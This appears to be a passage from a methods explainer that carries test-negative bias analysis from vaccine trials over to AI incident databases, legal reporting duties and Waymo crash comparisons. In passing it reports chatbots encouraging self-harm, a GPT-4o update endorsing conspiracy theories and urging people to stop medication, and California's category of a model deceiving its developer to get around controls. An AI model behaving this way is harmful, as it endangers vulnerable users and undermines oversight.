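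When the target is rare, most patients tested don't have it, so false positives can outnumber true cases. In the first row, there are 200 false positives and 100 real cases, and an intervention that prevents half of the disease appears to prevent 17%. Missed cases are the bigger problem when the target is common, because they then make up a large share of the negatives.

Typhoid was rare among the cultures in both trials, and blood culture almost never gives a false positive. In Malawi only 1.2% of cultures were positive. Liang and colleagues calculated that even if culture had caught just 30% of cases, the corrected efficacy would have been 81.0% instead of 80.4%. They consider the design safe when fewer than about 10% of cultures are positive, and doubtful in an outbreak like one in Pakistan, where 31% were. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting separate estimates, one using cultures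 with no growth as the test-negatives and one using cultures that grew something else, because missed typhoid cases are mostly in the first group. If the two estimates differ a lot, missed cases may be the reason.

Other studies have less room for error. Endo, Funk and Kucharski (2020), in *Bias correction methods for test-negative designs in the presence of misclassification*, found that the share of positive patients in published test-negative studies ranged from about 10% to 70%. They show that even a specificity of 97% can bias the estimate by 10 to 15 percentage points. False positives can bias ordinary trials too. According to *Measuring Vaccine Efficacy Against Infection and Disease in Clinical Trials*, this bias grows when infection is rare and when participants take frequent tests, because each test is another chance of a false positive.

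If the researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can undo the errors. In each arm,

true positives = [observed positives − (1 − specificity) × everyone tested] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and the true negatives are everyone else. In the 5% example, the intervention arm has 700 positives among 4,500 patients. Subtracting 5% of 4,500 leaves 475, and dividing by 0.95 gives 500, the correct number. Endo and colleagues extend the method to regression models that adjust for age and other characteristics.

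The correction matters most when false positives outnumber true cases, but an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate can then badly distort the estimated efficacy. Few laboratories know their specificity to within a percentage point. If the control arm has 100 true cases and the intervention arm has 50, 200 false positives in each arm would raise the observed counts to 300 and 250. Correcting with the true false-positive rate of 5% gives the true efficacy of 50%. Assuming a rate of 4% gives an efficacy of 35%, and assuming 6% gives 87%. At 7%, the estimated number of true cases in the intervention arm is negative.

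In the Singapore dengue trial, most patients had a quick combined test, and the crude efficacy was 65%. If that test wrongly flagged 3% of patients without dengue (an invented figure), the corrected efficacy would be about 73%. All of these calculations assume that the test makes errors at the same rate in both arms.

Mistakes about who received the intervention can distort the estimate just as much. Liang and colleagues calculated that if vaccination records in Malawi were wrong for 10% of patients, the estimate could be anywhere from 47% to 95%, depending on whose records were wrong. A trial that randomises areas depends on patients' addresses instead, which clinics can usually check more easily than an old vaccination card.

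### People who took the test for different reasons

*Test-negative designs with various reasons for testing* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a Californian study of face masks during the Covid pandemic in which 36% of participants had taken the test because of symptoms. Those participants supplied 78% of the positive results but only 17% of the negative ones.

As discussed earlier, pooling can mislead by combining a vaccine's effect on infection with its larger effect on illness. It can also mislead when the vaccine works equally well in both groups. In this constructed example, the vaccine halves everyone's risk, and the second group is staff whose employers screen them regularly and mostly require vaccination.

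| Reason for the test | Vaccinated, positive and negative | Unvaccinated, positive and negative | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 100 and 400 | 200 and 400 | 50% |
| Workplace screening | 40 and 3,960 | 20 and 980 | 50% |
| Both together | 140 and 4,360 | 220 and 1,380 | 80% |

Screening adds thousands of healthy vaccinated people to the negatives, so vaccination looks far more common among people without Covid than it really is. If unvaccinated people had to take most of the screening tests, for example to travel, the bias would reverse. Swapping the sizes of the two screened groups makes this vaccine appear to increase infections by 22%. Yu and colleagues give an example in which a vaccine that prevents 39% of infections appears to prevent none.

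Randomisation removes much of this problem, because routine screening should reach both arms equally. Contact tracing is a bigger problem, because an intervention that prevents cases also reduces the number of contacts who are tested, and so the number of test-negatives. Suppose an intervention halves everyone's risk, and clinics see 200 cases in the control arm, 100 in the intervention arm, and 400 patients who test negative in each. Tracers then test ten contacts of every case, of whom 10% are infected in the control arm and 5% in the intervention arm. The totals are 400 positives and 2,200 negatives in the control arm, and 150 positives and 1,350 negatives in the intervention arm, which gives an estimated efficacy of 39% instead of the true 50%.

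The simplest remedy is to use the fixed definition of the illness that also reduces selection bias. *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies* compares 66 studies of Covid vaccines. The 41 that used such a definition gave a pooled effectiveness of 81% against illness that led to medical care, and the 25 that did not gave 87%. For severe disease, the figures were 87% with a definition and 93% without one. Part of the gap arose because the studies covered different vaccines and variants. When the analysis adjusted for these and for earlier infections, the difference for severe disease remained, but the difference for illness that led to medical care could have been due to chance.

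Restricting the study in this way discards a lot of data. Yu and colleagues instead analyse each reason for testing separately. For people with symptoms, they use the odds ratio as usual. For screening and contact tracing, where the decision to test doesn't depend on feeling ill, they compare the proportions of vaccinated and unvaccinated people who test positive. They tried this on University of Michigan health records from the second half of 2021. Effectiveness was 77% among 1,087 people with symptoms and 33% among 22,106 contacts of known cases. Pooling everyone gave 40%, which describes neither group. It is close to the lower figure only because there were about twenty times as many contacts. The records did not state why people had taken the test, so the researchers inferred the reason from diagnosis codes and the type of visit.

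Combining separate groups makes the estimate more precise if the effect is the same in each. Yu and Jewell developed a way to do this for a planned Ebola vaccine trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which would have tested both patients with symptoms and the contacts of confirmed cases. Their method first tests whether the relative risks in the two groups agree, then estimates a single relative risk from both sets of data without mixing the counts. In simulations, it was more precise than using the symptomatic patients alone, but it was biased when the two effects differed. The outbreak ended before the trial could produce data for testing the method.

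All three remedies require accurate records of why people took the test. Graham, Tessier and colleagues (2023), in *Bias assessment of a test-negative design study of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness*, sent a questionnaire to people aged 70 and over from an English study that had informed government policy. Everyone in that study had reported symptoms when requesting a test, but only about two-thirds of the 8,648 who replied to the questionnaire said they had had symptoms. The share was 83% among those who had tested positive and 60% among those who had tested negative. Some had probably forgotten a mild cough, and others may have claimed symptoms to get a test. Keeping only those who confirmed their symptoms raised the estimated vaccine effectiveness from 88% to 92%. Other corrections lowered it, especially leaving out people who had put off vaccination because they were ill. With all the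 corrections combined, the estimate was 85% (68% to 94%).

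## What AI incident reports record

The trials described so far took their data from clinics or testing services, where researchers knew roughly why people had come. Reports about deployed AI systems come from several unconnected sources, and people's reasons for reporting differ from source to source.

| Source | Who reports | Trigger | What comes with the report | Who knows the amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
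| News-based databases | Volunteers, or software that scans the news | A published story | Links to articles | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Legally required reports | Mostly the developer | An incident above a severity threshold | An account of the incident | The developer |
| Flags inside a product | Users | An answer the user objects to | Often the conversation | The company |
| Proposed public channels | Anyone the system affects | An experience that seems harmful | A description, perhaps a transcript | Whoever runs the channel, if the company shares its figures |
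| Enforcement totals | The company | A breach of its rules that it detects | Usually nothing | The company |

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of alleged harms and near harms involving AI. Contributors send in news articles, and sometimes court filings or social media posts, and editors decide which describe an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor without contributors, using language models to pick out incidents from groups of articles supplied by a news service. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor.

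The two totals differ partly because the databases count incidents differently. The OECD's software groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a death may be counted as a second incident if a lawsuit brings it back into the news months later. The AIID sometimes combines several related events in one entry.

A harm has to pass through six stages to enter either database. Someone must be able to detect it, recognise that an AI system failed, keep a record, and pass the record to a person who reports it. The database must find the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the cases reaching each stage passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. A safeguard that affected a single stage, for instance by making people more aware that they were dealing with an AI, could change the number of recorded cases even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

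The AIID also depends on a small number of people. 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions, and most of those who described their methods send in stories they happen to read. If a few of them lost interest, the number of submissions could fall noticeably.

Some harms seldom become news. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. The most common specific harm was sexualisation, with 316 incidents. They warn against reading the counts as a ranking of what harms children most, because emotional dependence, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems build up in private and rarely produce a single event to report. This is plausible, but they had no count of unreported cases to test it against. Such harms are sometimes reported, as in the 79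 incidents that involved addiction or compulsive use.

The people harmed by an AI system may not be its users. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so an in-app button for reporting problems would not have helped them.

### More cases, but less harm per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading the raw counts can be. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support about it. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 concerned individual people. The others covered safety tests and general stories, including an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate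 cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the true numbers. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results on how often its models respond badly. The researchers combined these with figures on the number of users and applied the result to all chatbots. The last row below is the number of individual cases in the AIID divided by their estimate of bad responses.

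| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Cases per million bad responses | 0.8 | 1.5 | × 1.8 |

On these estimates, the risk in each conversation nearly halved while the number of conversations tripled, but someone who saw only the AIID cases would conclude that chatbots had become three times as dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues sort such results into four categories, according to whether use and harm per use are rising or falling, and call this one "mitigating". After allowing for rough margins of error, they give that label a probability of 59%, with 10% on "escalating", which here would mean that harm per use had also risen, and 32% on the data being too uncertain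 to classify.

The absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI's test used deliberately difficult conversations. The trend is more reliable, as long as the exaggeration was similar in both years. The last row of the table is the least certain, since the difference between two cases and six could easily be due to chance. That row also doesn't measure the share of injuries that reach the news, because most bad responses don't lead to an injury.

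Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out in a comparison over time. In trial terms, relative ascertainment must equal one. News coverage makes a constant bias doubtful. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect public attention to increase reporting and growing familiarity with AI to reduce it, and they suspect the second effect is much larger. For suicide and self-harm, the AIID cases are weak evidence of the opposite, perhaps because lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers attracted heavy coverage.

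### What companies must report by law

Companies know more about their systems' failures than journalists do, but the law makes them report only the most serious ones.

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice makes this duty more specific. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign it must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories must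 also watch the media for incidents and give users a way to report them.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance counts an incident as serious if it causes or could cause death, severe harm to people's health, permanent disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or major damage to property or the environment.

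In July 2026, however, an amending law postponed most obligations for high-risk systems. Obligations for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new dates apply to chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its duty may formally have applied since August 2026. But section 1, which defines high-risk systems, is postponed, so the duty probably covers few systems before December 2027.

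In the US, California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The California law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). The text of the law, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

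- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

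California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's form must include fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report through the state's portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

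These thresholds exclude almost everything ordinary safeguards are meant to prevent. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and one person dies, SB 53 normally does not require a report. EU law covers smaller harms, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, which are not required to pool or publish them.

### Flags from users and a proposed public channel

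Many chatbots have a button for flagging a bad answer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires AI services to give users a channel for reporting problems. A flag is the closest counterpart to a clinic visit, because the user chooses to report and the company can look up the conversation, the model version and the amount of use.

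Outsiders rarely see this information. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, AIID founder McGregor (2026) blames the fear of lawsuits, because a company's written record of harms could become evidence against it in court. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without describing them as harms. A researcher with access to these would have to work out which involved harm.

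*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more open system. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience to an administrator, which might be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The administrator would pool the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. A report might include the transcript and the user's comments for a chatbot, or the software's original text and the doctor's corrections for software that writes up medical appointments. In June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

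One model for AI incident reporting is the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, in which officials compare the number of reports with the number they would expect. An outside body would need usage figures from the company to make the same comparison for a chatbot.

So far, social media has partly filled this gap. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that relying on social media works only for problems that make popular posts. Some users had also deliberately provoked the worst answers, so the posts were not a reliable measure of how often the model behaved this way in normal use.

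An official channel could instead receive too many poor reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or vague rules could overwhelm a reporting system or discourage people from using it. They recommend mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for everything else.

### How many harmed people report

To measure reporting propensity, researchers need to know about the harms that nobody reported. This is possible in aviation, where a study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. In the whooping cough outbreak described earlier, doctors reported only about a third of the children with the typical illness.

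These two figures show how widely reporting rates can vary, but neither is a good guide to the rate for chatbots. A collision with a bird often leaves physical evidence, and several groups of trained staff can report it, whereas a chatbot user may never notice that an answer was wrong. Incident databases can't provide the reporting rate for chatbots, because they contain only reported cases. A company could estimate it by checking a random sample of conversations for harmful answers and calculating what share of those answers users had flagged.

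A safeguard's apparent effect could also depend on whose reports a researcher counts. In an emergency department study that Wei and Heim cite, medical staff most often identified new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others. Similarly, a warning on a chatbot's answers could change how often users complain without changing how often doctors or journalists report problems.

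A change in the product can have a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers a month and users flag 2% of them, or 20, through a menu. The company then adds a filter that halves the number of harmful answers, and in the same update it moves the flag button next to each answer, which raises the share flagged to 5%. It now receives 25 flags a month, although the number of harmful answers has fallen to 500. These numbers are invented, but companies often change several things in one update.

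### Banned accounts and removed content

Some companies publish the number of accounts they ban or the amount of content they remove. These totals depend on the company's own work as well as on its users' behaviour:

bans = accounts that break the rules × share the company detects × share of those it bans

Suppose 1,000 accounts break the rules, and the company detects and bans 20% of them, or 200 accounts. A better detector deters some users, so only 750 accounts break the rules, and it detects 40% of those. The company now bans 300 accounts, 50% more than before, even though the safeguard has reduced misuse by 25%.

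Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, and colleagues used such totals to test whether incidents are growing more slowly than use. Their incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on moderation, bans and reports of child abuse material. From 2023 to 2025, this index rose 3.8-fold while an index of use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This ratio also fell when they left out any single source.

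The fall depends heavily on what they counted. When they removed the AIID entries and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures, the ratio rose sharply, which they attribute partly to missing data for 2023. They could make only one comparison within a single company, OpenAI. Its moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Harm per message may have fallen by that much, or by more if OpenAI also got better at detecting harm.

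A single policy decision can account for most of these totals. OpenAI dropped a feature that let search engines find shared conversations and removed the existing links in bulk. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals because they would have made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024.

They also argue that their estimate is cautious, because bans and removals include harms that the companies prevented. That is true only if prevented harms make up a growing share of the total, because a constant share would not affect an index that measures change since 2023.

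### Whether raters agree

Whatever the source of a report, someone has to decide what kind of harm occurred and how serious it was. This judgement takes the place of the laboratory test used in a test-negative trial.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small check of such judgements. The tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents, and two experts independently classified ten of them. The researchers measured the experts' agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act.

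The researchers then compared eight language models with the answers the experts had agreed on after discussion. On the EU risk level, four models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. With clearer instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' answers at least as well as the experts agreed with each other on all five classifications. This is encouraging but probably overstates how well the model would do on other incidents, because the researchers had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents.

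Jiao and colleagues had two people classify a larger sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

Two raters may also agree and both be wrong, for example because they read the same misleading article. To correct a test-negative estimate for classification errors, researchers need the sensitivity and specificity of the classification, which they can't calculate from agreement alone. They would need a sample of incidents for which they had established what happened, for example from full transcripts and interviews. In a trial, they should also hide from the raters whether the safeguard was active, because knowing this could influence how they judge borderline cases.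 Hiding it would be difficult if the safeguard was a warning that appeared in the transcript.

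## Automated vehicles: crash reports with known mileage

Failures of driverless taxis are recorded more completely than failures of chatbots. The law requires operators to report crashes, collisions usually leave damage that other people can see, and one company publishes the distance its cars travel. Researchers can therefore calculate that company's crashes per mile, whereas outsiders have to guess the amount of use for most other AI systems.

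### What operators must report

Federal reporting in the US began in 2021. According to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page from NHTSA, the national road safety agency, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or human-supervised driver assistance if the system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash. At first, operators of automated vehicles had to report any physical contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines* that a June 2025 amendment added damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, so counts of minor crashes before and after that date are not comparable.

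The order was due to expire in April 2026, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. NHTSA has since applied to continue the reporting for three years, and the public files include crashes up to August 2026. Companies do not have to tell the agency how many miles they drive. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

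California requires more reporting than this, including from companies that are still testing automated vehicles. They must report collisions within ten days, however small the damage, and their mileage every year. The state finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, these expand collision reporting, require mileage data, and add reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that some provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in.

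### Crashes per million miles

Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers have to count the same thing. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi operator counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the human rate must count crashed vehicles too. Waymo puts the 2022 national rates at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a researcher used the first rate as the human benchmark, a fleet that drove exactly like humans would look nearly 80% more dangerous than them.

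The denominator should include only miles driven in similar places. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas. Waymo supplied the mileage figures for its own vehicles.

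| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% (60% to 94%) |
| Side-on and angled crashes | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% (41% to 74%) |
| Hitting another car from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% (63% to 98%) |
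| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% (−3% to 65%) |

The first row rests on 64 Waymo crashes, and the row for hitting another car from behind on only two.

Waymo's own researchers have published the other main series of comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covered 56.7 million miles. It divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The company now applies the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The first figure is based on about 183 Waymo crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 79% to 85% if only chance is considered. The second is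 based on three crashes, where the benchmark predicted 58. The reduction was 48% for rear-end injury crashes, compared with 96% for injury crashes at intersections.

### Crashes that human drivers don't report

A robotaxi's sensors detect even light contact, and its operator must report it by law. Human drivers often exchange details and drive away without reporting the crash. Relative ascertainment is therefore far from one, and researchers deal with this in three ways.

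A national study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the reported injury rate for human drivers by 0.68. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting varies from place to place, so the national estimate may be wrong for its cities.

Another option is to count only crashes that people almost always report. Waymo does not correct for underreporting of crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its cars had 82% fewer of those. The correction is therefore unlikely to explain most of the injury result.

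Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from Waymo's count. Three researchers read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They classed 25 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as reportable, 39 as possibly reportable and 308 as not reportable. The published result counts the 64 reportable and possibly reportable crashes. Counting only the 25 reportable ones would give Waymo 88% fewer crashes than human drivers, while counting all 372 would give it 83% more.

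The conclusion that Waymo crashes less is more secure than that range suggests, because 139 of the 308 rejected crashes would have to be reportable to remove the difference. The size of the reduction is less certain. Across all companies, the federal files mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the readers rejected, 42% of the possible ones and 68% of the reportable ones. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is conservative. However, applying those shares to Waymo's crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, not 64, and a reduction of 59%. The true reduction may be larger, since police might attend a minor bump because one of the cars has no driver.

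A seemingly objective rule for which crashes are serious, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can be worse than a judgement. Operators often tow a driverless car because it cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 federally reported crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When any tow made a crash count as serious, reversing crashes' share of serious crashes was ten times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes were classed as serious.

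### Which human drivers, and where

Critics object that the average driver is a poor standard, and a Streetsblog USA (2026) headline describes the bar as "way too low". Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so the comparison is with how people actually drive, not how well they could. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because no figure exists for how many miles they drive. The inclusion of older cars is a smaller problem. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than all human drivers and 86% fewer than drivers of recent models.

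The choice of comparison area can matter more than correcting for under-reporting. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed 35% less than humans in San Francisco, compared with 76% less in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are police-reportable may explain the difference. The San Francisco benchmark could also explain it, because it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. This benchmark puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, because the company uses county data and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Correcting 1.27 for under-reporting raises it only to 1.87, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 64% below that figure instead of 90% below Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer, since dense streets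 have more crashes, but much of the 90% reduction depends on it.

Another problem with injury counts is that a robotaxi often has nobody inside who could be injured. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people in other vehicles and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

Unlike the dengue trials, these comparisons were not randomized. Waymo chose the cities, and its customers chose most of the trips. Nearly half of its 64 crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27%. Researchers can't adjust for this because they don't know how many miles people drive at each speed limit or time of day. Such differences could explain the whole 68% only if human miles were about three times as dangerous as Waymo's for reasons unrelated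 to the driver. That seems unlikely after matching by city and road type, but smaller differences could easily shift the estimate by several percentage points.

### Drivers who were not at fault

Road safety researchers lacked mileage data long before robotaxis. They know how many young drivers crash, for example, but not how far young people drive. A method called quasi-induced exposure estimates how far different groups drive from the crashes. In a typical collision between two vehicles, one driver makes a mistake and hits whoever happens to be there. The drivers who were not at fault should then be roughly a random sample of the traffic, and a group that drives twice as far should appear among them twice as often.

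The calculation has the same form as the test-negative odds ratio:

relative rate of causing crashes = (at-fault crashes, driverless ÷ at-fault crashes, human) ÷ (not-at-fault crashes, driverless ÷ not-at-fault crashes, human)

At-fault crashes serve as the test-positives and not-at-fault crashes as the test-negatives. Both counts depend on the miles driven and on how complete the crash records are, so both factors cancel in the ratio of the two counts. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 1,000 crashes of each kind, and driverless cars cause crashes at half the human rate per mile.

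| What happens | Driverless, at fault | Driverless, not at fault | Estimated relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Only 60% of the driverless cars' crashes are on record | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Observers swap the roles in 10% of crashes | 55 | 95 | 0.58 |
| Operators blame the other driver for half of the crashes their cars cause | 25 | 125 | 0.20 |
| Driverless cars also avoid 40% of other drivers' mistakes | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
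| Driverless cars brake abruptly, so others hit them 50% more often | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |

The human figures stay the same in every row because a crash between two human drivers adds one driver to each column, even if observers swap the drivers' roles.

The method differs from a test-negative study in who decides the category and when. Patients with a fever usually go to the clinic before anyone knows whether they have dengue, whereas drivers often know who caused a crash before they decide whether to report it. A driver at fault may therefore be keener to settle privately. The category also depends on a judgement about fault instead of a laboratory test, and the party making that judgement sometimes has an interest in the answer.

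The last two rows of the table violate the assumption that the intervention does not affect the comparison condition. A flu vaccine has no obvious way to prevent other colds, but an automated car that detects traffic in all directions and reacts quickly should avoid some crashes that would have been another driver's fault. The method then underestimates the car's safety benefit.

Jang applied the method to driverless cars from all operators, using rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The method uses the rear vehicle as a proxy for the driver at fault. Driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers is one, because every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Leaving out the largest operator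 gave a ratio of 0.14, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.45, so the estimate for the smaller companies is imprecise.

Operators write the crash narratives, and this affected the results when Jang used a language model to extract which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The model identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only seven of these, although it was instructed to ignore fault and use the geometry of the contact. Jang therefore used the contact areas for the main estimate.

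Which car struck the other doesn't establish fault either. Teoh and colleagues judged that automated vehicles were the striking car in 3 of 53 reportable rear-end crashes but probably the main contributor in 7. A car that stops suddenly for no reason can cause the car behind to hit it. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak reassurance, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the one behind hits it. California's new reports of hard braking could provide a better check.

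Waymo publishes its mileage, so the method can be tested. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo's cars hit another car from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Quasi-induced exposure gives a ratio of 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15, which means an 85% reduction in rear-end crashes caused. Using miles gives 91%. The estimates differ because Waymo's cars were hit 40% less often per mile than human drivers. Waymo's cars may avoid some careless drivers behind them, and if so, 91% is the better figure. Or the readers may have rejected too many minor crashes of both kinds, and if so, 85% is better because the method corrects for this. The test-negative totals in a dengue trial have the same ambiguity. With so few crashes, the 40% difference could also be due to chance.

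### News reports against mandatory reports

California's records also provide a rare check on incident databases built from news reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the timing of 75 automated vehicle incidents in the AIID with that of the collisions companies had to report to the state. They sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control, based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising.

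A month fell in the same phase in both sources 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, meaning agreement was barely better than chance. The monthly counts were also almost unrelated (correlation 0.12), and allowing for delays of up to six months in news coverage did not improve the match much.

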